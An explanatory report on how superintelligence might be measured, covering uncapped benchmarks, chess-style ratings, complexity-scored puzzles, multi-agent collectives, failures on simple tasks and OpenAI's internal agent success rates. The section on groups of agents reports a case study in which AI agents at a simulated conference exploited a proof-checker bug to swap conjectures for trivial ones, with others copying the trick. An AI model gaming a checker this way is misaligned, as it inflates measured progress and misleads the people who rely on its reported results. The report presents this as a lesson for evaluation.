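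Ten thousand people working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work, about 2.5 million times as much as one person does in two weeks. A tier of two-week projects therefore can't test whether an agent meets this standard. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would be completely impractical as a benchmark, because running it would take years and a huge number of people. They also doubt that anyone would recognise a superintelligence that was only given mundane tasks.

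### Tests that go beyond the best human

*From AGI to ASI* calls for benchmarks that measure general ability, can still distinguish between systems above expert level, and need little human labour. Genewein and colleagues consider building one of a practical size an unsolved problem. They list several possible approaches, each of which removes the ceiling on what can be measured but has a drawback.

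The simplest option is a score like Dong and colleagues' logarithmic one, but without the cap. This works only for tasks where more is better. It wouldn't work for company accounts, because they are either right or wrong and an expert can already get them right.

Head-to-head contests don't need a reference answer at all. In chess, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to win a share of the points equal to

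E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 to 99%. The scale has no top, so it can rank chess programs that no human could beat. However, a rating only compares a system with its opponents, so once a system wins every game, no one can measure its lead until someone builds a stronger rival. Chess ratings also measure only chess. Genewein and colleagues suggest a more flexible contest in which AI systems write tests that separate other AI systems as clearly as possible, but people would still have to check that those tests measured something worthwhile.

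*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to calculate the difficulty of a puzzle before anyone has solved it. Each puzzle is a sequence to continue, such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The maker starts from the rule, here "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so they know the answer without solving the puzzle. The solver sees only the sequence and has to find the rule.

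The difficulty, in bits, is the smallest value over all rules that give the right continuation of

(bits needed to state the rule, given the sequence) + log₂(tokens used to carry it out).

The higher the probability a small language model assigns to a rule after reading the sequence, the fewer bits the rule takes. If a rule takes 30 bits and needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) tokens to carry out, the difficulty is 30 + 10 = 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the effort of a systematic search through possible rules, so searching for this rule would take up to about 2⁴⁰, or a trillion, steps.

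Puzzles with a second plausible answer don't qualify. After the letters a, b, b, c, c, the next letter could be c, if the rule is to write the nth letter n times, or d, if the rule is to write a once and each later letter twice. The two rules are about equally simple, so the maker has to show more letters or discard the puzzle.

Hernández-Orallo gave a first set of puzzles to 12 language models. The models solved harder puzzles less often (rank correlation −0.79), and their ability scores correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The certified puzzles extend about 190 bits above the strongest model tested. In that range the test relies on extrapolation, because no model has yet solved the puzzles that would show whether the calculated difficulty is right. That figure is also only an upper limit, since somebody may find a simpler rule that the maker missed. Although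 the scale has no ceiling, this first version measures a narrow ability, and being extremely good at continuing sequences wouldn't show that a model could run a laboratory.

Solving an open problem is the most direct evidence that an AI system has gone beyond what people have done. An AI system that helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, for example, would succeed where generations of mathematicians have failed. But Genewein and colleagues warn that feedback from open-ended problems is sparse, which makes evaluation slow and measured progress noisy. Solving one problem is also weak evidence that a system can solve the next.

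Their report also discusses the "abstraction barrier", a possible limit on what such successes prove. On this hypothesis, systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones from raw observation. A model trained only on texts from before Newton would then be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test for superintelligence in 2025, asking whether a system with only the information Einstein had could come up with the theory. A mathematical benchmark avoids this issue, because someone has to state each problem in existing concepts before a program can check the answer. A proof may still need new concepts, but they don't count toward the score.

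### One agent or a million copies?

Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to be a collective, with millions of instances working in parallel. Even if individual models stopped improving at about human level, large groups of them might surpass human organisations by dividing up problems and sharing what they learn. They treat this as an open question and ask which kinds of tasks groups can do better than their individual members. They propose looking for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's ability grows with its size.

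Most benchmark scores describe one run by one agent, so they may understate what a company could do with a million copies of that agent. Likewise, the reference answer for a professional task usually comes from one expert's project, so an agent that beats it hasn't necessarily outperformed the profession as a whole.

Groups of agents also make scores harder to trust. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and others in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the problems got difficult, one agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick and used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A count of accepted proofs would have shown rapid progress, although much of it came from this one exploit.

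### Failures on simple tasks

Superintelligence in this sense covers virtually all tasks, so failures on easy tasks count against it as well as failures on hard ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind and Google benchmark from November, contains 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The tasks include counting how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form families of four closely related variants.

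The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on single attempts. When they had to be right consistently across a whole family of prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Given four attempts, the same models could solve every family, so they seem to have the ability but don't use it reliably.

Much of the drop is simple arithmetic. A model with a 97% chance of answering correctly each time gets four independent answers right only 89% of the time, and so would a person with the same error rate. The prompts also aren't a random sample of simple tasks, because the first one in each family qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 failed it at least once in four attempts. The results therefore probably overstate how often leading models fail at simple tasks in general.

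The pattern of errors is more informative. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Older results are similarly uneven. According to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*, the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, while leading models outperformed human chemists on average on a chemistry benchmark. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, therefore argue for measuring this unevenness and publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

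How much a weakness matters depends on whether superintelligence means a very high average or superiority at almost everything. Suppose one agent scores 100 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, and another scores 90 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 91 against 90, but would be useless for any job that depends on its weak ability. Genewein and colleagues borrow a theoretical measure that averages performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simple ones, but their working definition requires superhuman ability on virtually all tasks of human interest.

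A lapse such as misreading a neon sign doesn't by itself rule out superintelligence. Kelly and colleagues tested models without tools, and an agent that could enlarge the image might read the sign correctly. A weakness is stronger evidence if it persists with tools and affects many kinds of work. Poor vision could be such a weakness, since an agent that misreads a screen can fail at almost any job that involves graphical software.

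### What happens in OpenAI's own research

Measuring agents on real work can check whether their benchmark ability carries over. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that, between March and October, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight hours. OpenAI made these measurements with its own models and staff, and outsiders can't repeat them.

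These gains are substantial, but some benchmarks may exaggerate them. OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in the official harness. Across all tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, the pass rate in Codex rose only from 24.0% for GPT-5.5 to 34.2% for Astra, a smaller improvement than on OpenAI's research tasks. Professional work with checkable results may therefore be a better guide to real progress than games, although these comparisons don't cover exactly the same months or models.

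Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run and serve models. By broader category, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks between August and October, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The average success rate therefore depends heavily on which tasks people give the agents.

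The 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmark-based task lengths and OpenAI's own data may be smaller than it looks. He notes that an expert may finish a benchmark task up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled people who set the human times. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap to about threefold. Much of the discrepancy could then come from how people measured task length, rather than from agents doing worse in real work.

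Open-ended research is a harder case. In the test that gave agents six days to answer the questions from two unpublished AI papers, AI as Normal Technology found that both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. The agents' own reviews identified many of the flaws that the experts later criticised, but the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so more time or money would probably not have helped much.

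Agents can be very useful long before they can do such work alone. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer with a 2024 model. Agents' effect on the pace of research can also be hard to predict from their unaided success rates. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate Anthropic's progress substantially, but then found that the pace had nearly doubled.

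The researchers who pre-trained GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as OpenAI's report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.
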